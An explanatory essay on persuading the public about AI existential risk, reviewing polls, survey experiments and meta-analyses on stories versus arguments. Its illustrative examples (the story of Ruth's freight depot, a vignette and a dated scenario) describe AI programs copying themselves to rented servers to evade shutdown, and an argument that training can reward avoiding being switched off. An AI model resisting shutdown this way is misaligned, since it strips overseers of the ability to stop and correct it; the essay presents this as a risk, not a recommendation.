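# How to Persuade People to Take Existential Risk Seriously: Stories, Examples, Analogies, Arguments and Tone

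## The task of the communicator and how persuasion is measured

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone lived, but a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people and then ended would not, because the survivors could rebuild. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). With AI, the fear is that companies will build systems that outdo people at almost everything and then be unable to control them.

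Anyone who believes this and wants something done about it has to convince other people, and the subject makes that hard. Human extinction has never happened, so the speaker can't point to millions of earlier cases, as a doctor warning a smoker can, and has to argue from mechanisms and from events that only partly resemble it. The speaker also has no victims to show, whereas a famine charity can put a child's face on its leaflet.

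Researchers also disagree about the probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Campaigners can therefore truthfully report either "one in twenty" or "about one in six" from the same survey. Such estimates also vary with the answer format.

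The claim also sounds familiar. Films about machines that turn on their makers are decades old, and preachers have predicted the end of the world for much longer, so far always wrongly. A listener who dismisses the new warning as another false alarm is using a sensible rule of thumb. But the rule has a flaw, because nobody would be left to look back on a prediction that came true.

The word "AI" itself makes the risk harder to explain, because listeners picture different things when they hear it. One pictures a chatbot, another the program that picks posts for a social media feed, and neither of these seems like an existential threat. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and identified communication across groups, such as colleagues, friends and family, as one of four recurring difficulties in making sense of the technology.

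### The forms a message can take

Communicators have tried many kinds of message on this problem. The differences between them are easiest to see when they all make the same small claim, that an AI system working towards a goal may act to prevent its own shutdown because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

A direct argument gives reasons for a stated conclusion, without a story.

> Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for finishing tasks. A system that is off cannot finish its task, so this training can also reward whatever keeps the system running, including ways to avoid being switched off.

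Each sentence there depends on the one before, so a reader who rejects one step can reject the conclusion. A list gives separate reasons, so some can hold even if others fail.

An off switch may fail for four reasons. A program that is off cannot finish its task, and developers cannot fully work out a system's aims from its inner workings. A system with internet access may be able to copy itself to another machine, and firms that depend on a system will put off shutting it down.

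A narrative is a connected series of events that happen to characters, told with a beginning, a development and an outcome.

> Ruth ran the night shift at a freight depot where an AI program sent out the lorries. At two in the morning she saw that it had routed nine of them over a closed bridge, and she pressed stop. The screen went dark, but the lorries kept moving. After reading the maintenance plan, the program had started a second copy of itself on a rented server. Ruth didn't find the copy until dawn, and by then one lorry was in the river.

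A vignette describes a single concrete case and needs no development or ending. Vignettes run from a sentence to about a page, and the case can be real or invented.

> A freight company's routing program copied itself to a rented server an hour before engineers planned to shut it down.

A scenario is a step-by-step account of how a future event could come about. It can do without characters, and it often carries dates.

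> In 2028, freight firms let AI agents rent servers without asking anyone. In 2029, developers reward the agents for completed deliveries, and agents that keep spare copies of themselves complete more of them. In 2030, a fault appears and the firms order a shutdown, but the spare copies keep running.

The last form is the intuition pump, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment designed to lead its audience to one intuitive conclusion.

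> Imagine a courier who earns money only for delivered parcels and cares about nothing else. A guard at the front door has orders to send the courier home. The back door is open and unguarded. Which door does the courier take?

Nobody has to state the answer. It depends mostly on the words "cares about nothing else", and a critic would challenge those words.

Real messages mix these forms. A book can open with a narrative, move to a direct argument and close with a list. Any of these forms can also be two-sided, meaning that it includes objections to the message's own conclusion, with or without answering them. A researcher who wants to know which element changed people's minds has to separate their effects.

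### Five things a message can change

A message can "work" in at least five ways. It may change the probability people assign to the event, how much they worry about it, or the priority they give it relative to other problems. It may also raise support for a policy, or lead people to act, for example by donating, writing to a legislator, voting or changing careers.

Persuading someone that the risk from AI is high does not by itself make it matter to their vote. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data,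 argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no impact in their own lives. People may also tell a pollster "likely" without much conviction, or see nothing they could do about the risk.

Support for AI regulation can be much more common than fear of AI. When the polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens to select all the feelings they had about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 23% chose "scared", yet 75% wanted more regulation. With support already this high, a message has little room to raise it, so an experiment that measures only support for regulation in general may find no effect even when the message has changed other opinions.

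### Where audiences start

Polls in 2026 have produced very different figures for what sounds like a single opinion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a September poll of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later. With The Argument's poll and a YouGov question about technology in general, they line up like this:

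| US poll | What the respondent had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

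The wording probably explains much of the spread, though opinion may also have moved between spring and autumn. Calling extinction "likely" commits a person to much more than being "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" threaten survival. In the Politico poll, 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, so a headline writer could have chosen 17%, 37% or 63%.

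Questions about concern have a further ambiguity. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 19% answered "very" and 27% "somewhat". Someone could answer "very concerned" because they think extinction is probable, or because they think it is very unlikely but would be terrible, so the answers measure worry but don't show how likely people think extinction is.

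Changes in poll results over time are safer to interpret than any single result, provided that the question stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. General unease about AI did not rise over a similar period. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited, and 52% said "more concerned" in both summer 2023 and June 2026.

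Answers about policy also depend on the options a poll offers. When the Politico poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The polls also bear on who should deliver the warning. In the Quinnipiac sample, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

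### Why a before-and-after survey proves less

The obvious way to test a message is to survey people before and after they receive it. Kestin and Soares did this in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book's argument. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections and questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience did the same for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

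The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. But the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band. Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard "a little" about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Agreement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, rose from 93% to 96%.

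The talk probably did change some minds. No news broke during that hour that could explain the shift, and people's starting estimates did not predict who moved, which makes it less likely that extreme answers simply drifted back towards the middle. But Kestin and Soares concede that people may feel pressure to report a high risk just after hearing a speaker argue for one. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and nobody knows how they would have answered the second. The audience also chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. No comparison group heard a different talk, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker or the occasion.

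When surveys are further apart, outside events can change people's answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 Americans who answered the same questions in February–March and again in June–July. Their opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 percentage points, although the researchers had sent them no message. If a campaign group had posted leaflets to these people in April and compared the two surveys, it would have credited the leaflets with the entire rise. Individual answers can also change when the average does not. The share who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed, yet the correlation between a person's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect stability.

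A randomised survey experiment removes most of these doubts by including people who do not get the message. The researcher recruits, say, 1,000 people and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. One group reads the message. The other, the control group, reads nothing or a text of similar length on an unrelated subject. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researcher subtracts the control group's average from the other group's. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of worriers, sceptics and science-fiction fans in each group, and any news reaches both. The difference between the averages is therefore the effect of the message plus some chance error, which shrinks as the groups grow.

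What an experiment can show depends on the comparison group. If the control group reads nothing about AI, the experiment can show that a story about Ruth's lorries changes beliefs. To show that the story form matters, the researcher needs another group that reads the same facts as a plain argument. Even with random assignment, participants may guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and their answers a minute after reading are weak evidence of their opinions a month later.

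### How large is an effect?

Experiments use different scales, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average; on a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of it. The effect size is then

d = (average of the message group − average of the control group) / SD

Suppose people rate their worry from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and the message group averages 56. The effect size is then d = 6/20 = 0.3. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the median reader of the message is more worried than about 62% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The groups still overlap heavily. If one person is drawn at random from each, the reader of the message gives the higher rating about 58% of the time.

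Some studies report a correlation, r, instead. Give everyone in the control group the number 0 and everyone in the message group the number 1, with equal numbers of people in each; r measures how closely the answers follow that code. It works out as r = d/√(d² + 4), where the 4 appears because a variable split evenly between 0 and 1 has an SD of one half. Solved for d, this gives

d = 2r/√(1 − r²)

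A correlation of 0.17 looks negligible, but it converts to 0.34/0.985, or about 0.35 SD, slightly more than the effect in the worry example.

Detecting effects of this size requires large samples. An experiment needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 SD at the usual 5% significance threshold. For 0.1 SD, it needs nearly 1,600 in each group, so a small experiment that finds no effect may have missed a real one.

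The same effect produces a different change in percentage points depending on where the audience starts. If attitudes follow a bell curve and people give a certain answer once their attitude passes some threshold, a shift of 0.3 SD would raise the share of The Argument's voters who call extinction likely from 27% to about 38%. It would raise the share who put AI among their top two issues from 6% to about 10%.

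## How long stories change beliefs, and whether they do it better than plain exposition

The story about Ruth and the freight depot contains no claim for a reader to dispute. The reader wants to know where the lorries are going and whether Ruth will find the second copy of the program. By the end they may take it for granted that a program can survive being switched off, although nobody has given them a reason to think so. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how this could happen.

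A story begins to change a reader's beliefs by holding their attention. A reader following nine lorries towards a closed bridge has little attention left for anything else. As they picture the dark screen and worry about the drivers, their attention, imagery and feelings all focus on the same events. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this state transportation. They took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with some of what is true there and comes back slightly changed.

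A transported reader may also identify with Ruth, seeing the night's events from her point of view and wanting what she wants. That can build trust, so the reader may accept a view of the program from Ruth that they would have questioned from an expert. Transported readers also raise fewer objections. A reader of the direct argument about shutdown can pause at any sentence to ask whether developers really train systems that way. A reader of the story has to step out of it to ask how a routing program pays for a rented server, and most would rather find out what happens. Green and Brock add the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read unless they make an effort to disbelieve it, and an absorbed reader has less attention to spare for that effort.

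Absorbed readers are also less aware that anyone is trying to persuade them. People tend to resist a conclusion when they feel pushed towards it (reactance), and they feel less pushed by a story that looks like entertainment. If every step works, the reader adopts a new belief without examining it.

Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, developed these ideas into the extended elaboration likelihood model. The original model, by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, predicts that people with the motive and the time to think will weigh a message's arguments, while everyone else will rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation. In the extended model, which covers stories, the reader's absorption in the plot and response to the characters replace interest in the issue. The model therefore predicts that people who disagree with the message, or don't care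 about its subject, may still accept it as long as the story holds their attention. This prediction is attractive to anyone trying to reach people who find the idea of human extinction absurd.

### Which steps have been tested

Green and Brock wrote a questionnaire to measure transportation. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, including "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and, scored in reverse, "I found my mind wandering". In their first three experiments, students read a nine-page true story, "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping centre. The story contains no argument that malls are dangerous or that such patients need supervision. Still, students who scored above the median for transportation thought stabbings were more common than the other students did. In the largest experiment, with 274 students,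 the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations. Across all three, the more absorbed readers were also more willing to restrict psychiatric patients and saw the world as less just.

This correlation could arise because people who already think the world is violent find a murder story more gripping. Green and Brock tested this with 50 students who had answered the belief questions five to nine weeks before reading the story, and found that the earlier beliefs did not predict absorption. But some people may be more impressionable than others, and they would report both more absorption and more fear. To rule that out, the researchers had to change how absorbed people were.

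They managed it in their fourth experiment, with a gentler story about a boy and his dog who are stranded on an iceberg without food and refuse to kill each other. Some students read the story normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old, and their average transportation score was 59.0, compared with 63.8 for the normal readers, on a scale from 15 to 105. Everyone then rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a 7-point scale. The average was 4.50 among students who had read an unrelated story or none, 4.65 among those who had looked for hard words and 4.86 among those who had read normally. The task had removed a little over half of the story's effect.

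This is the best evidence that absorption causes belief change, but it isn't conclusive. The readers who hunted for words remembered slightly less of the plot, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on the memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. The task may also have effects besides reducing absorption, such as putting people in a critical mood.

The evidence on counter-arguing is weaker. In the second experiment, 69 students marked every passage that rang false to them, and the more absorbed students marked fewer. That fits the theory, but doubts may also break absorption, which would produce the same pattern. The experiment was too small to test whether absorption changes beliefs by reducing doubts. Absorbed readers also liked the murdered girl more, but liking the characters could account for the change on only one of the four belief measures.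 Liking a character is also weaker than identifying with one, which Green and Brock did not measure.

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) fills part of the gap. It combined results from several experiments and found them consistent with the idea that stories increase transportation, or absorption in the story, which in turn increases persuasion. The evidence that transportation increases persuasion is still largely correlational, because researchers can randomly assign people a text but not a degree of absorption. Green and Brock also didn't directly test whether absorbed readers fail to notice that someone is trying to persuade them.

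They tested whether it matters if readers think the story is true. They told some students that "Murder at the Mall" came from a newspaper and others that it was a short story, and in the third experiment they told a further group that it was a doctor's dream. The label made almost no difference to how absorbed students were or what they believed. About a third of the students in the third experiment could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was true, which might have explained the result. In the fourth experiment, students had to confirm the label before they began and nearly all remembered it, but the fact and fiction labels still had equal effects. This is encouraging for speakers who warn of an unprecedented catastrophe, because they have no true story of it to tell, though the finding comes from two short stories read by American students. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic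 evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, pooled many more experiments and got mixed results on whether fiction persuades as well as fact.

### Stories compared with no message

Braddock and Dillard used a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, to test whether stories change minds, not whether they do it better than plain exposition. They found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, and of 0.19 for attitudes, equivalent to about 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations. The result for beliefs rests on 37 comparisons with 7,376 people. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it rests on only five comparisons.

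Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, collected a larger set of 77 experimental comparisons, all using films, television, radio drama or podcasts, with 24,380 people in 12 countries. In 63 of them the control group received no message or an unrelated one, and in the other 14 it received the same information in a non-narrative form. The table gives both sets of results in SD, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) in brackets.

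| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one | Story against a non-narrative message |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Priorities | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.46) | no studies |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 (−0.19 to 0.30) | 0.08 (−1.86 to 2.01) |
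| All outcomes together | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |

The middle column leaves little doubt that stories can change beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Small studies in the collection did not report larger effects than big ones, so there is no sign that researchers left studies that found no effect unpublished. Dramas commissioned to teach a lesson had about the same effect (0.23 SD) as films and series made to entertain (0.24 SD).

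Campaigners have reason to expect smaller effects than laboratory experiments find. The average effect was 0.32 SD in the laboratory, where people sit down and watch what the researcher gives them, but 0.11 SD in field experiments, with an interval that included zero. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a shift of 0.11 SD would raise the share of The Argument's voters who say AI is likely to cause extinction from 27% to only about 31%.

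Only four of the studies measured people's priorities, and the result is too imprecise to show whether stories have any effect on them. Priorities are what a message on existential risk most needs to change, since few of the voters who think extinction is likely rank AI among their top issues.

The papers also cover subjects very different from extinction. About a third test whether stories reduce prejudice, for example against migrants or people with HIV, and another third deal with health. Stories affected prejudice somewhat more than other outcomes, perhaps because they are a good way to get to know somebody from another group. That advantage would not apply to a story about a future catastrophe, which has no such group to introduce.

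### Stories compared with plain exposition

Every interval in the right-hand column of the table includes zero. Rahmani and colleagues estimate that stories are ahead of plain exposition by 0.23 SD overall, but the data are also consistent with a small disadvantage or an advantage of 0.6 SD. For beliefs, the estimated difference is almost exactly zero. Stories moved beliefs by about 0.3 SD compared with nothing, so plain exposition presumably moves them by about as much. This is a rough inference because the two figures come from different experiments.

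*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. The largest direct comparison discussed here is between stories and statistics, and covers 65 pairs of messages and 13,113 participants. The average difference was 0.03 SD in favour of stories (a correlation of 0.016), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval excludes an average advantage of even 0.1 SD. Stories did have an advantage in health messages that urged people to prevent an illness.

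*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 health studies, found a correlation of 0.063 in favour of stories, or about 0.13 SD. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker examined 14 studies that each compared one story with one non-narrative message. Stories had more influence on attitudes and intentions but no advantage for beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention*, another health meta-analysis, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised perception of environmental risks and intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions,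 and their effect was stronger when the figures were local.

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers measured different outcomes. On beliefs, three of the meta-analyses found no advantage for stories, and one of those three found statistics more persuasive. On intentions, most of the meta-analyses lean towards stories. One explanation is that numbers and reasons bear directly on whether a claim is true, whereas deciding to do something depends more on feeling. Choi and colleagues' result may fit this pattern, even though perceived risk sounds like a belief. Questions about perceived risk often combine how likely people think an event is with how much it worries them, and a story could increase the worry without changing the perceived likelihood.

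Statistics, such as a researcher's probability estimate or a table of flood damage, don't explain how the harm would come about, but a plain exposition can explain it in detail. An experiment in which stories persuade people more than bare figures do is therefore weak evidence about how stories would compare with a well-written explanation, which is the likelier alternative in a message about AI.

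Emotion is a third source of difference. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and concluded that anecdotes have the advantage when people are emotionally engaged. An overall average near zero can therefore hide the fact that stories work better on some subjects and worse on others. Human extinction could be either kind of subject, because the harm is extreme but most people feel little about it. None of these meta-analyses looked at it separately.

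The choice of studies also affects the results. Rahmani and colleagues left out printed stories, and Oschatz and Marker left out every experiment without a follow-up. Each collection has 14 comparisons, so a few unusual experiments could noticeably change the average.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect a story to raise people's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe more than a clear explanation would. It gives somewhat more reason to expect the two to differ in how they affect what people feel and intend to do.

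### The story of Mamtha

A series of experiments on charitable giving compared stories directly with philosophical arguments, and shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. Christopher McVey thought that stories could change moral behaviour where philosophical argument seemed to fail. He and Eric Schwitzgebel first reported the results in *Narrative but Not Philosophical Argument Motivates Giving to Charity* (2018).

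One group of participants read the true story of Mamtha, a ten-year-old Indian girl. Drought has left her father in debt, and a broker offers him an advance in return for farm work. The job turns out to be in a sand mine, where her parents haul mud for 16 hours a day and the owner beats her father when he asks to leave. Mamtha looks after the younger children and expects to work in the mine herself. Then a charity, funded largely by ordinary donors, helps local officials free the families. Mamtha goes back to school and plans to become a doctor.

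A second group read an argument in seven numbered steps, in the style of the philosopher Peter Singer. The central step is that if you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything nearly as important, you ought to do so. Other steps are that donations to effective charities prevent suffering and death, and that neither distance nor the number of other potential donors lessens the duty. The conclusion is that not donating is wrong. Some explanatory paragraphs compare a $20 donation with a fancy restaurant meal or a concert ticket. A third group read both texts, and the control group read a passage from a school physics textbook.

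Every participant then had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise any part of it to one of six charities. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants*, reports that the control group and the readers of the argument each promised about $4 on average. Those who had read the story about Mamtha promised about $1 more. Adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. Answers to five questions about attitudes to charitable giving followed the same pattern.

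An extra dollar out of ten is a substantial change, but because participants had a 10% chance of winning, promising it cost them ten cents on average.

The gap between stories and arguments narrowed when the researchers tried more texts. In the four experiments of *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022), donations rose by about $1 in all the story conditions and in some of the argument conditions. The texts that worked seemed to do so through transportation, which the researchers measured with a version of Green and Brock's questionnaire. An argument can evidently absorb people too, if it engages their imagination and interest. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* also reported an increase in donations from an argument based on Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. By 2025, Schwitzgebel was giving a talk titled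 "Philosophical Arguments Can Boost Charitable Giving" (Bauer, 2025).

Readers of Schwitzgebel's 2022 article raised the more basic objection that the story and the argument differ in much more than form. Kyle Thompson pointed out that the argument addresses "you" and can read as a scolding, whereas the reader of the story is a bystander to a successful rescue. The story also ends with Mamtha freed from slavery, while a reader of the argument can only hope to relieve a small part of an enormous amount of suffering. Nobody can think that Mamtha deserved her poverty, and her rescue is evidence that donations work, which readers of the argument have to take on trust.

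The philosopher Matthew Lindauer, who with Singer had written the winning entry in a contest for arguments that raise donations, added that the extra paragraphs could have put people off. They repeat the demand, compare it with a night out and remind readers that the beneficiaries "are not members of your community". Schwitzgebel found the objections plausible. He replied that he and his colleagues had added the paragraphs to make the texts equally long, and had not tested which features of the stories made them effective. They had also chosen their four stories from about 200 on charities' websites, and the most promising ones tended to feature children or teenagers and end hopefully.

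The experiments show that a well-chosen charity story raises donations, and does so more reliably than the arguments the researchers tried. But they don't isolate the effect of telling a story, because no group read the facts of Mamtha's case, including the rescue, as a plain report.

The objection matters even more for existential risk, because writers can't copy the features in dispute. A story in which humanity dies out can't end with a rescued child, and a group that works on AI safety can't show donors a catastrophe that didn't happen. A writer can invent a near miss, as in Ruth's story, but an invented ending is no evidence that donations work. "Murder at the Mall" ends badly, and readers who were absorbed in it still shifted their beliefs, so a story may not need a happy ending to change what people think, though it's unclear whether it needs one to affect donations.

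Average effects can't show whether philosophical arguments work very well on a small group of people. One reader guessed that they do in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The discussion was titled *Narrative but not philosophical argument motivates giving*, and the reader said Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality" had been a massive influence on them. An experiment that caps donations at $10 would hardly detect such people, since someone who goes on to give away a tenth of their income looks the same in the data as someone who gives $10 once. The fields that deal with existential risk may depend more on a few people who change careers than on thousands who are slightly more worried.

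### How long the effects last

Most researchers question people a few minutes after the story ends. In Rahmani and colleagues' collection of experiments, the average effect was 0.27 SD when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 SD when they waited between a week and two years. The difference is not statistically significant, but the two averages come mostly from different experiments with different stories, so they are a poor guide to how much a story's effect fades. Where researchers questioned people both soon after a story and again much later, the effect nearly always shrank, although in some studies part of it remained after more than a year.

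Oschatz and Marker set out three possibilities for how the effects of stories and plain exposition compare over time. Both may fade at the same rate, as newer messages displace them. The effects of stories may fade faster, because people remember a conclusion better when they have worked through the reasons for it, and readers absorbed in a story do less of that work. Or they may fade more slowly, because people keep thinking about the characters for days and pay more attention to related news.

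Oschatz and Marker found that stories still had a larger effect than plain exposition on attitudes, intentions and behaviour at follow-up, but again found no difference in beliefs. The effects of stories therefore don't seem to fade quickly enough to erase their lead, though they could be fading at the same rate as those of exposition or more slowly. The follow-up results come from 2,459 people, a modest number for 14 studies that each measured several outcomes.

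In a study by Green and Donahue (2011), cited in the notes to an interview with Melanie Green on the podcast Opinion Science, stories continued to persuade people after they had learned that the stories were false. A campaigner who publishes a vivid account of an AI incident and later has to correct it can't count on the correction to undo the effect.

### Do stories reach people who would avoid an argument?

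A story that persuades its readers no better than an essay could still be more useful if more people read it, especially people who disagree. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that this may be the main advantage of narrative entertainment. Viewers in several of their studies enjoyed stories more than equivalent information. For example, people rated a drama about detecting cervical cancer as more interesting than an instructional film on the subject. But participants in these experiments couldn't choose what to watch, so the experiments can't show whether stories attract people who would have avoided the information.

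Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, gave people that choice. The congeniality bias is the tendency to pick information that agrees with what one already believes. The researchers thought opponents of a message might prefer a story, because they could dismiss a single case as untypical, or avoid it, because it might stir up feelings they don't want to have.

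In the first experiment, 548 people from Britain and the United States answered questions about their attitude to refugees. They then read summaries of three texts favourable to refugees (a short story, a journalistic report about particular people and a fact sheet) and chose one to read in full. Wimmer and colleagues had predicted that people with more negative attitudes would be more likely to choose the short story or the report, but these people were less likely to. The odds of choosing either one over the fact sheet were about 50% higher for each standard deviation by which a person's attitude was more positive.

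A second experiment with 1,023 people found almost no relationship. When the researchers pooled both experiments, the odds rose by 19% per standard deviation, a statistically significant but small increase. Labelling the story as fiction made no difference.

In a third experiment, 220 people chose between the journalistic report and the fact sheet, then gave their reasons. Those who chose the fact sheet mostly expected comprehensive information, while those who chose the report expected an emotional experience more than information. This fits the idea that opponents avoid stories because of the feelings involved. But if that were the reason, people who generally avoid strong emotions should be more likely than others to let their attitude to refugees guide their choice, and in the second experiment they weren't.

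In the third experiment, 62% of people chose the story. If the pooled figure from the other two experiments applied to them, about 58% of people one standard deviation more hostile than average would choose it. More opponents would still pick the story than the fact sheet, because stories are more popular overall. The results contradict the claim that stories especially attract unwilling readers, but they don't show that unwilling readers avoid them.

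Every participant in these experiments also had to read something favourable to refugees, whereas someone scrolling through a phone can choose football instead. The summaries differed in content as well as form, since only the fact sheet mentioned the economy. A fairer test for existential risk would offer people who doubt that AI is dangerous a choice between a story about it, an explanation of it and something unrelated, and record what they chose before measuring their beliefs. Unlike a story about refugees, a story about machines escaping control looks like the films that doubters already think the warning comes from, so they might skip it.

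## Direct arguments and lists of reasons

Someone who skips a story about runaway machines because it sounds like a film plot may still read an argument, since an argument's purpose is clear from the start. But readers can also see exactly where they could disagree with an argument. It can change their minds only if they understand it, accept its premises and see that those premises are relevant to the conclusion.

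Readers may be unconvinced by the same argument for different reasons. One such argument is that training may reward an AI system for avoiding shutdown. The reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the system, so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. A reader who pictures it as a kind of treat, and replies that machines don't want treats, needs this explained before they can understand the argument. Another reader understands it but thinks developers would notice such behaviour and penalise it. A third may accept the whole argument but ask what a routing program that avoids shutdown has to do with human extinction. More evidence about training won't help that reader, who needs the steps that lead from one program to the whole species.

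Each of those steps can fail. If an argument has five steps and a reader gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If a list instead has four independent reasons, each with a 20% chance of being correct and each sufficient for the conclusion, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Adding a fifth reason can't lower that chance. Real lists gain less than this because their reasons overlap. AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, warns that the arguments in its own list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), often rely on the same scenarios or evidence. Experiments on real readers suggest that an extra reason can do harm, though by this logic it should at worst be useless.

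### Clear conclusions and strong reasons

Speakers sometimes leave their conclusion unstated for fear of seeming pushy, or keep their reasoning vague so that critics have less to attack. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) brought together meta-analyses that compared such messages with more explicit ones. The last column converts the correlations into standard deviations.

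| What the message does | Experiments | Correlation | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its conclusion openly | 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Makes a specific recommendation, not a general one | 18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Names the sources of its information | 13 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Spells out its supporting arguments | 18 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Raises objections and answers them | 42 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Raises objections without answering them | 65 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

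Stating the conclusion openly helped as much with people who opposed it as with people who already agreed. The experiments dealt with subjects such as condom use and dental care, so they are only indirect evidence about how to persuade people about extinction risk. But they suggest that a speaker who wants governments to license large AI training runs should say so, and not just call for AI to be "taken seriously".

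O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a writer can make. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 0.39 SD, and more evidence was more persuasive than less by about 0.46 SD. Both were among the larger effects. These figures are differences between two versions of a message, so a small one can mean that both versions worked well.

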